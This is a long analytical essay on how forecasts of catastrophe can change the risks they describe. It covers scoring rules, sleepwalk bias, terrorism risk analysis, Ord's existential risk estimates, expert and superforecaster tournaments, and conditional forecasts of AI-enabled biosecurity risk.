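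All of these methods require someone to measure the risk after each announcement. A traffic service can do this because it can compare its predictions with actual traffic every day. But the experts would need roughly a hundred independent cases to tell a risk of 8% from one of 15% by counting disasters, and with a global catastrophe they might never see a second case. They would have to know in advance how people will respond and calculate the fixed point from that.

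Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must also know how far people will believe the forecast. If people in the first example only half believe the experts and so react half as strongly, the accurate forecast is 15.4% instead of 12.5%. So even if a correct forecast exists, no one may be able to find it.

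### When fear adds to the risk

In the examples so far, alarm reduces the risk. If alarm raises the risk instead, *b* is positive, and a small danger can grow into a large one. Suppose two hostile countries have a 1% risk of war when nobody is alarmed, and each percentage point that analysts announce adds 0.9 points because both sides mobilise. Then R(*p*) = 0.01 + 0.9*p*, and the accurate announcement is 10%, of which 9 points come from the mobilisation it causes.

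There can also be more than one accurate forecast. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50%, but a 99% chance if the forecast is 50% or higher, because customers then panic. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would both be accurate. The forecaster can't work out which number is right from the bank's accounts alone, because the published number determines whether customers panic.

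Palacio-Vera attributes the difference to how people react to one another. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like customers in a bank run. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy. Forecasts tend to be self-fulfilling among trackers and self-defeating among hermits. A warning about a dangerous technology could reach both kinds of people. Some developers might slow down, while others might conclude that the technology is powerful and that they should get it first.

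### When no accurate forecast exists

Simon's argument that an accurate forecast exists needs one main assumption, that the risk changes continuously with the forecast, without sudden jumps. On a graph with the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting risk up the side, both from 0 to 100%, accurate forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. The curve showing the resulting risk must start on or above the diagonal at 0% and end on or below it at 100%. Because the curve has no jumps, it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

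Governments' responses to forecasts often change abruptly at a threshold. Suppose a government acts only if experts announce a risk of 10% or more, and its action cuts the risk from 20% to 2%. The risk is then 2% if the experts announce 10% or more and 20% if they announce less, so no figure they announce can be correct.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a similar example in which policymakers impose social distancing only if forecasters think a surge in Covid-19 cases is more likely than not. Some people call this the prophet's dilemma. The forecasters can avoid it by giving a separate probability for each policy, here 20% without social distancing and 2% with it.

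The dilemma is less common than the example suggests, because forecasters are rarely sure where a government's threshold lies. Suppose it is equally likely to be anywhere from 5% to 15%. As the announced risk *p* rises through that range, the chance of government action rises steadily from zero to one, and the average risk is 0.29 − 1.8*p*. The accurate announcement is therefore about 10.4%. It is accurate only as an average across the possible thresholds, since the actual risk will be either 20% or 2%. Because *b* is −1.8, trial and error would not find it.

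Economists disagree about how often accurate public forecasts exist. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that most self-defeating predictions have at least one correct version. But in Jordan's (1980) model of an economy, in *On the predictability of economic events*, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

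Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who randomises can match outcomes on average even if the response to the forecast jumps. In the threshold example, the experts could announce just under 10% four times out of nine and exactly 10% the other five times. The risk would be 20% in the first case and 2% in the second, averaging 10%. Over many forecasts, their record would look excellent if the forecasts were rounded to the nearest percentage point. The average is of little help for a single catastrophe, because whichever number they announced would be wrong.

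### Accurate, but for what purpose?

Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a disaster happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the forecast can't affect the event, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

If a forecast changes the event, an accurate forecast may not get the best expected score. In the first example, where R(*p*) = 0.20 − 0.6*p*, the accurate announcement of 12.5% has an expected score of 0.109. Announcing 22.7% lowers the true risk to 6.4%, so the forecast overstates the risk by a factor of more than three, yet its expected score is better, at 0.086. The forecaster scores better because a rare event is easier to predict than a fairly common one.

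The incentive to exaggerate happens to make people safer here, but it does harm in the bank example. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would both be accurate there, but their expected scores are 0.048 and 0.010, and lower is better. A forecaster who cares only about the score should therefore forecast 99%, which starts the panic.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) draws the general distinction behind these examples, between "stable" and "optimal" prediction models. A model is stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use would not change it, and optimal if its expected error is as low as possible once its effect on the data is included. A model can be one without being the other. In one of the paper's examples, a lender predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The lender's records may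 confirm the prediction without showing that the borrower would have struggled at a lower rate. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules generally fail to reward correct forecasts when the forecasts affect the outcome.

People who forecast disasters often also want to prevent them. Experts who have the same evidence and agree about the danger may therefore announce different numbers, depending on their aims. In the first example, an expert who wanted to minimise the risk would announce at least 33%, which reduces the risk to zero if people believe the number. One who wanted to be right would announce 12.5%, and one who wanted to describe the risk if nobody responded would announce 20%.

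The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that climate scientists often sound more alarmed in the popular media than in their papers because they worry that a forecast which counts on people to cut emissions would weaken the concern that leads people to cut them. That seems plausible, though journalists also tend to choose the most dramatic findings. Exaggeration stops working once the audience expects it. If people learn to halve every warning, an expert who wants to convey a 20% risk has to say 40%.

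### Do forecasters expect too little of people?

In 2016 the philosopher Stefan Schubert argued that forecasters tend to underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster. He called this "sleepwalk bias", because such forecasts assume people will sleepwalk into trouble. His examples included Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution, predictions that the world would run out of resources, and the Y2K bug, which could have made software that stored years as two digits fail on 1 January 2000.

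Schubert suggested two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. The other is that people confuse predictions with warnings. A warning describes what will happen if nobody acts, so it will look too pessimistic if someone later judges it as a prediction.

Ignoring how people respond to a risk could bias a forecast by a large amount. Suppose a disaster has a 20% chance if nobody responds and a 2% chance if people do, and there is a 70% chance that they will. The overall probability is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2%, or 7.4%. A forecaster who ignores the response will say 20%, which is 2.7 times the overall probability.

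Critics questioned some of the examples. Malthus argued that population growth would meet limits, and that people could stay within them by having fewer children. Lists of failed prophets often include him as if he had simply predicted that the world would run out of food. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war mostly because the Soviet Union collapsed, and hardly anyone had planned that collapse as a way to avert disaster.

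People have also foreseen many disasters and failed to stop them. The critics' examples included the Second World War, the collapse of major fisheries and climate change. Lists of averted disasters can also mislead because the people who compile them may not think of losses before their time as disasters. American chestnut trees, for instance, once filled the forests of the eastern United States, but few Americans today miss them.

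Schubert accepted that people sometimes do sleepwalk into disasters, and that other biases might make forecasts too optimistic overall. He wanted forecasters to distinguish dangers that people can see and act on in time from those they can't. A proper test of sleepwalk bias would need a representative sample of past warnings, including forgotten ones, and a record of what people did about each. Without that evidence, sleepwalk bias is a good reason to ask what response a forecaster has assumed, but it doesn't justify cutting every forecast of disaster by a standard amount.

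The correction can also defeat itself. If people stop worrying because they expect others to prevent the disaster, fewer of them will try.

### Why a successful warning looks like a false alarm

Suppose experts warn of a 20% risk over ten years, the government acts, and nothing happens. The warning may have been sound, with action cutting the risk from 20% to 2%, or it may have been unfounded, with the risk at 2% all along. The chance of a quiet decade is 98% in both cases, so it gives no evidence about which explanation is right.

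If the government had ignored the warning, the chance of a quiet decade would have been 80% with a sound warning and 98% with an unfounded one. Even then, a quiet decade would have favoured the sceptics' view by only about 1.2 to 1.

To find out whether a warning was justified, we need evidence about what would have happened without the response. Sometimes this comes from comparing places that responded differently. Several countries that spent little on fixing the Y2K bug had few serious failures, which sceptics take as a sign that richer countries spent too much. The comparison is imperfect, because the countries that spent little often relied less on computers and could use software that others had already repaired. In other cases, scientists can calculate what would have happened. Chemists understand how chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone well enough to work out how much of the ozone layer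 would have been lost if governments had not agreed in 1987 to phase them out.

This matters for base rates because records of past events include people's responses. Suppose 50 countries receive the same sound warning, all of them act, and one suffers the disaster. An analyst will later find a base rate of 2%, which is a fair forecast for a country that keeps its precautions. If all 50 governments see the low figure and abandon their precautions, the expected number of disasters in the next decade is ten.

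Decades of fear of nuclear war may have led governments to build hotlines, sign treaties and behave more carefully in a crisis. The years without nuclear war reflect the risk with that fear in place, so we can't infer from them how much of the fear people could safely lose.

### An adversary who studies the defences

If you predict a friend's half-marathon time, a friend who wants to prove you wrong can run slower. A commenter on the essay about self-defeating predictions gives this as a case where no correct forecast may exist. Terrorists have a stronger motive to respond to what defenders expect. Terrorism is also where risk analysts have most directly debated whether methods for natural hazards and machines still work when someone is choosing what to attack.

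The dispute began with a US government assessment of bioterrorism. A 2004 presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security to assess the risk regularly, and the department chose probabilistic risk assessment, the method nuclear engineers use for reactor accidents. In 2008 a National Research Council committee criticised this choice and wanted the department to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries who watch the country's defences and pick the attack that serves them best.

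Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the department's approach. They start from a common formula:

**Risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequences**

The first factor is the hardest to estimate. They propose asking intelligence experts, and note that experts find it easier to say which of two attacks is more likely than to estimate the probability of either.

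The best argument for giving numbers is that the alternative is often vague language. A 1951 US intelligence report called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the report, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but readers at the State Department assumed something much lower. When Kent asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

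Ezell and colleagues accept that terrorists adapt, so they propose estimating the probabilities for the current defences and again after the defences change. They argue that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, and that in this respect there is "no fundamental difference" between terrorism and natural or engineered systems.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) illustrates how a forecast can change the risk it describes by imagining terrorists who can read the defender's analysis. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. If the attackers avoid the top two because they expect strong defences there, and the bottom two because those seem too hard, they will choose the third, and the attacks the experts called most likely will never happen. If the attackers instead trust the experts and choose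 whichever attack is ranked first, the ranking will always be right, even if the experts ranked the attacks at random.

#### Two targets

A second example from Brown and Cox shows that keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem. An attacker can carry out only one attack, on target A or target B. Both sides know that an attack would have a 30% chance of success at A and 60% at B. A successful attack on an unprotected target kills 1 million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts the deaths at either to 200,000.

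B looks like the obvious choice for the attacker, so the defender might put everything into protecting B. But suppose the attacker can first find out whether an attack on B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and the attacker then goes ahead. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The expected number of lives saved is:

- **Protecting only B:** 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
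- **Protecting both:** 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Protecting both targets is better because it reduces expected deaths from 180,000 to 144,000. If the attacker could learn nothing useful beforehand, they would certainly attack B. Protecting only B would then save 540,000 lives, and splitting the defences would save 480,000. The right decision therefore depends on what the attacker can find out, which the defender's original probabilities do not include.

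Brown and Cox also suggest that better-informed attackers may be less of a threat. If the attacker can research both targets, and attacks only when success is certain, the chance of an attack falls from 100% to 72%. But every attack then succeeds, so without defences expected deaths rise from 600,000 to 720,000, and the defender is worse off by that measure.

The attacker in this example ignores the defences and wants only to succeed. Suppose instead that the attacker can see the defences and wants to kill as many people as possible. If the defender protects only B, the attacker will choose A and kill 300,000 people on average, even without any research. If the defender protects both, the attacker will choose B and kill 120,000.

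#### When the count itself misleads

A long record of past attacks can also mislead a defender. In another invented example from Brown and Cox, the defender has data on more than 2,000 attacks of two types, but only the attackers know which attacks their elite members carried out.

| Attackers | Type A success | Type B success |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
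| All, as the defender sees them | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

The defender sees that type A attacks succeed four times as often as type B and strengthens the defences against them. But type B is easier for both groups, and type A has the better record only because elite attackers usually chose it. If the new defences push everyone towards type B, and each group's success rates stay the same, the overall success rate rises from 29% to 49%. The figure for elite attackers depends on only 11 cases, so a real analyst should be cautious about it. Even so, the example shows how an accurate base rate can lead to a harmful decision if it reflects choices that the decision will change.

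#### Is probability the problem?

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In the two-target example, multiplying probabilities still gives the correct answer if the analyst works out the chance of an attack on B from what the attacker might learn. The mistake was to treat that chance as a fixed input, as engineers can treat the chance that a pump fails. Brown and Cox agree that analysts can model the attacker this way, and Ezell and colleagues are open to combining several methods.

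But I think Brown and Cox are right on the main point. Re-estimating the probabilities after the defences change is too late if the government has already spent the money on the wrong target. The government needs to know how attackers would respond to each option before it chooses one. If it doesn't know what attackers can find out, it can look for a defence that works tolerably well in all the plausible cases, as Brown and Cox recommend.

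In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) argue that a defender should concentrate resources where they reduce the expected damage most when the threat is chance, but spread them to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site when the threat is an adversary.

Suppose a flood would cause damage of 100 in one town, where the yearly chance of a flood is 2%, and 80 in another, where the chance is 1%. The government has 40 units of protection, each of which reduces the damage in one town by 1. An attacker could cause the same damage as a flood, but would choose the town that would lose more.

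| Protection (first town, second town) | Average yearly flood damage | Damage from one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 0 | 2.0 | 80 |
| 30, 10 | 2.1 | 70 |
| 22, 18 | 2.2 | 78 |

Putting everything into the first town is best against floods, and the 30–10 split is best against an attacker. The split in the last row is roughly proportional to the possible damage. Golany and colleagues say this is a common practice, but they find that it isn't the best policy for either kind of risk.

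The same distinction applies to pandemics. Health agencies preparing for natural outbreaks can concentrate on the viruses most likely to spread from animals. But if they defend only against those viruses, someone designing a pathogen can see which ones to avoid.

### Can you predict your own decision?

Forecasters sometimes have to predict their own behaviour, as when a government estimates the risk of a war it might start, or a laboratory estimates the risk from a system it might release. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can sensibly predict their own choice while still making it.

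Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn are the best-known defenders of the view that philosophers summarise as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Part of the argument is that if you are already certain you won't resign, you are no longer seriously considering it. Levi says in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that while you deliberate, the only thing you can fully believe about your choice is that you will take exactly one of the options.

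One traditional way to measure a belief held with less than certainty is to see what bets the person would accept. But if you offer an official a large enough bet that she will resign, she may resign to win it. The bet can therefore change the decision she is betting on, much as a public forecast can change the risk it describes.

James Joyce, a philosopher who defends the opposing view, replies that this shows only that bets are a poor way to measure such beliefs. Alan Hájek goes further and argues, according to Vavova's summary in *Deliberation and prediction*, that the thesis conflicts with mainstream ideas about belief and decision-making, has absurd consequences and has only bad arguments in its favour. Taken literally, it would mean that an official who is deciding whether to sign a budget can't say how likely the budget is to become law, although journalists can. Someone who has broken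 ten New Year's resolutions also has good evidence about whether they will keep the eleventh, and it would be strange to ignore that evidence just because they are still deciding.

Some of the disagreement is about what the thesis claims. Levi says that he and Spohn think probabilities for your own actions have no useful role in deliberation, not that they are incoherent. Joyce considers beliefs about your own actions essential to being an agent, but agrees that they don't help to justify the choice. Both sides can therefore accept that thinking you will probably do something is not a reason to do it.

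The note *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the weaker claim that nobody can *always* predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about the agent and the situation, and even if the agent doesn't choose at random. One example would be a stubborn person who hears every prediction and does the opposite. Like the government with a sharp threshold, this person has no fixed point, but an observer who kept the prediction secret could still get it right.

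These arguments have a practical use for an organisation that controls the risk it is estimating. Suppose a laboratory's new AI system has failed a safety test. Releasing it would carry a 40% chance of disaster, and holding it back a 1% chance. An outside analyst who knows the laboratory's history thinks there is a 90% chance that it will hold the system back. The analyst therefore estimates the total risk at 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40%, or 4.9%.

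The analyst can reasonably give the 4.9% estimate to an insurer or a neighbouring country, but the laboratory's directors shouldn't use it to decide whether to release the system. If they release it because the risk is only 4.9%, the risk becomes 40%. The estimate was low because the analyst expected them to be careful, so they can't use it as a reason to be less careful. They should compare the 40% risk if they release the system with the 1% risk if they don't.

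The directors do need to predict their own behaviour when the choice lies in the future. Before they build the system, they should ask what they would do after a failed test two years from now, with a rival about to launch and investors impatient. Their past behaviour is evidence of what they would do, and their present good intentions may be only weak evidence. If they think there is a 10% chance that they would release the system anyway, they can act on that prediction now, for example by giving an outside body the power to block a release. If that cuts the chance of release after a failed test to 1%, the risk after such a failure falls from 4.9% to about 1.4%.

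## What do published estimates of existential risk assume people will do?

The outside analyst in the last example had a 40% risk for one decision and a 1% risk for the other, and could combine them only by guessing what the laboratory would decide. Anyone who publishes an estimate of existential risk has to make similar guesses about governments and companies. Some forecasters state their assumptions, but others give only a number, and readers have to work out how much preventive effort the forecaster assumed.

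### Ord's estimates

In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimates a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He explained many of the figures behind this total in two interviews, one with Wiblin and colleagues and the other the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020). The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* discusses the rest.

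| Source of risk | Chance in 100 years | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 | Survival of humans and related species, geology, asteroid surveys |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | The survival record, adjusted by judgement for travel and medicine |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Judgement about war and its effects on climate |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Climate science, and judgement about extreme warming |
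| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Judgement |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Judgement about motives and technology |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | Judgement |
| Other human-made risks, such as lasting dystopias | 1 in 50 | Judgement |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Judgement, in two steps |

If the sources are independent, these figures combine to about 18%, which is close to 1 in 6. Making the natural risks ten times as large would raise the total by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so almost the whole estimate depends on judgements about what people will do.

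Ord rates engineered pandemics more than 300 times as dangerous as natural ones because someone may intend the harm. Natural pathogens evolve to spread, which killing the host often hinders, whereas a weapons designer can aim to kill. He worries more about states with weapons programmes and small groups that want to kill everyone than about researchers who modify viruses to study them, since the researchers' viruses are only somewhat worse than wild strains. He points out that students in science competitions reproduced two major advances in biotechnology within two years, so the number of people able to do such work is growing fast. These are reasonable grounds for a higher estimate than the natural one, but they aren't enough to choose between 1 in 30 and 1 in 300.

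For AI, Ord starts with a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century. If they do, he thinks there is a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future:

**0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 1 in 10**

Splitting the estimate makes it easier to update. Someone who became certain that such a system was coming, but still accepted the 20%, would double the estimate to 1 in 5.

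#### The response Ord assumed

Ord writes that his figures already allow for the efforts he expects people to make as the dangers grow. Without a serious response, he thinks the total risk would be about twice as high, or 1 in 3. He also thinks people might have time to eliminate the risk that remains in his estimate.

A total of 1 in 6 fits very different beliefs about that response. You could be confident that people will halve the risk, or you could think they are equally likely to eliminate it or do nothing. Several years of inaction should worry you much more if you held the second belief.

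Ord estimates that the possibility of war between great powers adds more than one percentage point to existential risk this century. That is over ten times his figure for nuclear war, so most of the added risk must come from such a war, or the fear of one, worsening other risks on the list.

Ord says each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, so his 1 in 10 for AI could be anything from 3% to 30%. The forum post calls even this range surprisingly narrow for such an uncertain subject, and notes that the book doesn't say exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. The main scenario is an AI system that seizes control, but it isn't clear whether the estimate also includes a dictator who uses an obedient system to take over, or a gradual handover of power to machines. Each would require different precautions.

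#### Later revisions

In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord reviewed what had changed since he finished the book. He gave no new numbers, explaining that the old ones were heavily rounded and that none had moved very far. He thought climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, while some changes had raised the risks from pandemics and AI and others had lowered them.

The climate estimate fell for two reasons. Countries had acted to limit their emissions, which made the most extreme path unlikely. Scientists had also narrowed the likely range of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Climate policies lowered the risk itself, so abandoning them could raise it again. The narrower range showed that the risk had always been lower than people feared, which a change in policy wouldn't alter.

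Covid-19 provided some evidence that a forecaster could misjudge both the political and the scientific response to a threat. In the book, Ord had expected people to unite against a clear and present danger. They did at first, but within months they had split along national and political lines, and he found spending on defences against future pandemics disappointingly weak. Scientists, however, produced several vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten years.

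Ord has since discussed AI without publishing a new total. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), he called the danger "certainly less speculative now" than when he wrote the book, but said people should respect the able researchers who think it overblown. Wiblin (2026) reports in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that by July 2026 Ord's median date for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval from about three years to more than a hundred years away. Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress.

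These dates imply a chance of between 50% and 90% that such a system is built within a century. If we kept Ord's 2020 estimate of a 20% chance that such a system would then lead to existential catastrophe, the risk from AI would be between 10% and 18%. Ord hasn't endorsed that calculation, and his 20% estimate may also have changed.

He does expect danger to prompt action. If AI improves gradually, he argues, leaders will be able to see the threat in existing systems and may agree to limits that look politically impossible today. But he warns that a sudden jump in capability could skip the smaller failures that would otherwise alarm people. The speed of progress would then affect both how dangerous the systems are and how well people respond.

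### The 2022 tournament

One person's estimates may reflect temperament as much as the evidence. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts, explained their reasoning and tried to change each other's minds. Some were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years away.

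According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people, the medians were 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

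The main questions let each forecaster decide how people would respond. A superforecaster who answered 0.38% might think dangerous AI is unlikely, or that it is likely but governments would stop it in time. Those beliefs have opposite implications for whether governments need to do more, and the median doesn't show which one a forecaster held.

#### How far do base rates explain the gap?

At the *L* = 0.1 standard, humanity's 200,000-year survival limits the natural risk of extinction between 2022 and 2100 to about 0.09%. The superforecasters put the risk from AI alone at four times that, so they didn't simply apply the natural base rate to AI.

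Base rates could still explain much of the disagreement. One commenter on the results noted that the people most and least worried about AI differed mainly over whether to take an inside or outside view. An outside view starts from how often similar things have happened, such as extinctions or new technologies that people feared, while an inside view starts from how the particular technology works and what could go wrong.

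Suppose everyone agrees that the outside view gives a 0.1% chance of extinction from AI and the inside view gives 6%. Someone who gives the inside view only 5% of the weight gets

**0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 6% = 0.4%**

while someone who weights them equally gets 3.05%. These invented numbers reproduce almost the whole gap, even though the two people agree about everything except how far to trust detailed arguments about a technology with no track record. This would also help explain why participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks too. A general distrust of such arguments would lower all three.

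The make-up of the groups probably also matters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about AI. Half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. Few participants changed their minds, despite cash rewards for persuading others. One participant doubted that written comment threads suited such complex topics, and another recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback.

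The wording of a question can matter even more. Members of the public gave answers about a million times lower when the institute asked for the odds of extinction instead of a percentage. Wording should affect experts and superforecasters less, because they are more used to probabilities, but nobody tested how much less. Even an effect a thousandth as large could outweigh the eightfold gap between the two groups.

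#### Who has been right so far?

By 2025, organisers could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3%, and experts at 8.6%.

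| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each of the four results favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. Together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but all four depended heavily on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

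The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. These rules worked partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. So past frequencies and trends performed well on average, while forecasters underestimated progress in the technology they disagreed about most.

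These results don't settle who is right about extinction. Participants who did better on the short-term questions did not give higher or lower estimates of long-term risk than the others. The experts predicted AI benchmarks more accurately, which is a reason to take their view of AI capabilities more seriously, but a forecaster can predict a system's capabilities correctly and still be wrong about whether people can control it.

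### The 2026 expert panel

Asking for separate estimates under different circumstances can make a disagreement clearer. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel did this in a survey between 19 May and 10 June 2026, summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The panel asked how likely an AI-related catastrophe was if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and if it is rapid. It defined a catastrophe as the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. In the slow case, AI remains a capable assistant. In the rapid case, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

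| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The rapid-progress figures convert to hazard rates of about 0.2% per year until 2050 and 0.1% per year after that, so the experts don't seem to expect a constant danger. They may think that a dangerous transition will be over by 2050, or that people will have learned to manage the risk. The medians are rounded, though, so we shouldn't read too much into them.

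The slow case sets the pace of AI progress only until 2030, so AI could still become far more capable in the remaining 70 years of the century. Neither case includes an assumption about what governments will do, and experts differed on whether early disasters would lead to protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

The panel's other forecasts give some idea of when warnings and responses might come. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The superforecasters said 70%, so they were not generally complacent about AI. Both groups gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would block the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. That question defines a response narrowly. Days after the survey closed, the US government ordered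 Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models, but the order didn't count because the models had already been released.

#### Combining the two cases

To get an overall probability from the panel's figures, we also need the chance of rapid progress. Call it *q*, and suppose for simplicity that progress must be either slow or rapid:

**P(catastrophe by 2100) = *q* × 10% + (1 − *q*) × 2%**

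Suppose two forecasters agree that the existential risk from AI is 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it isn't. If one thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance, their overall estimate is 4% (2.5% + 1.5%). If the other gives it a 75% chance, theirs is 8% (7.5% + 0.5%). If they published only these totals, they might argue about whether AI can be controlled when they actually disagree about how fast it will improve.

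In an earlier wave, the panel gave slow progress an average probability of 28% and rapid progress 23%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. If the risk under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the total risk is between 3.8% and 7.8%.

The formula works for one person's beliefs, but not necessarily for a group's medians. Here is an invented panel of three:

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
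|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| Ben | 10% | 2% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Carla | 50% | 5% | 30% | 17.5% |
| **Median** | **50%** | **2%** | **10%** | **2.8%** |

If we put the medians for the first three columns into the formula, we get 6%, more than twice the median of the forecasters' actual totals. The 4% and 8% above are therefore totals for people who hold those particular views, and we can't treat either as the panel's forecast.

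We also can't conclude that slowing AI down would cut the risk from 10% to 2%. Worlds with slow progress may differ in other ways. For example, governments may cooperate better, or the technology may be harder to build. A policy that slowed progress without changing those things might have a smaller effect, or a larger one if people used the extra time well.

### Estimates that specify the response

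In the survey mentioned earlier, Saeri and colleagues asked experts directly about human responses. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody takes new action. With practical countermeasures, only five were above 10%. Catastrophic harm could mean large financial losses, more than a million deaths, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The experts clearly think action would help, but different experts may have had very different "practical countermeasures" in mind.

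The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* avoided most of this vagueness. In it, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then gave new estimates for specific AI capabilities and safeguards.

| Circumstances | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
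|---|---|
| None specified | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards are specific enough for a government to adopt. Companies would keep the most capable models' weights private and stop users from bypassing their restrictions. Firms that make synthetic DNA and RNA would have to screen customers and orders. The experts think these steps would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. If the influenza capability arrived and there was a 50% chance of governments and companies taking these steps, the overall risk would be about 0.8%.

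This design also avoids the prophet's dilemma, because a government can read both the 1.25% and the 0.4% estimates without its decision making either one wrong.

#### When the condition comes true

Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but when researchers ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Although most forecasts were much too late, the participants had said in advance how they would change their risk estimate if AI reached that level.

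Their original 0.3% estimate implied a low chance that the capability would arrive early. Suppose one person held all the median views. If the risk is 1.5% with the capability and zero without it, the chance of having the capability is 0.3/1.5, or 20%, which is the highest it can be. If the risk without it is 0.2%, the chance is only about 8%. Once the capability has arrived, that person should start from 1.5% instead of 0.3%.

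The full adjustment may be too large. An expert who expected the capability in the 2030s may have pictured AI that was also better at many other things, including helping people with practical laboratory work. A model that passes a written test years earlier might not be as dangerous as that. Safeguards may also have improved. These are reasons to ask the experts again, but the old baseline is no longer a sensible forecast.

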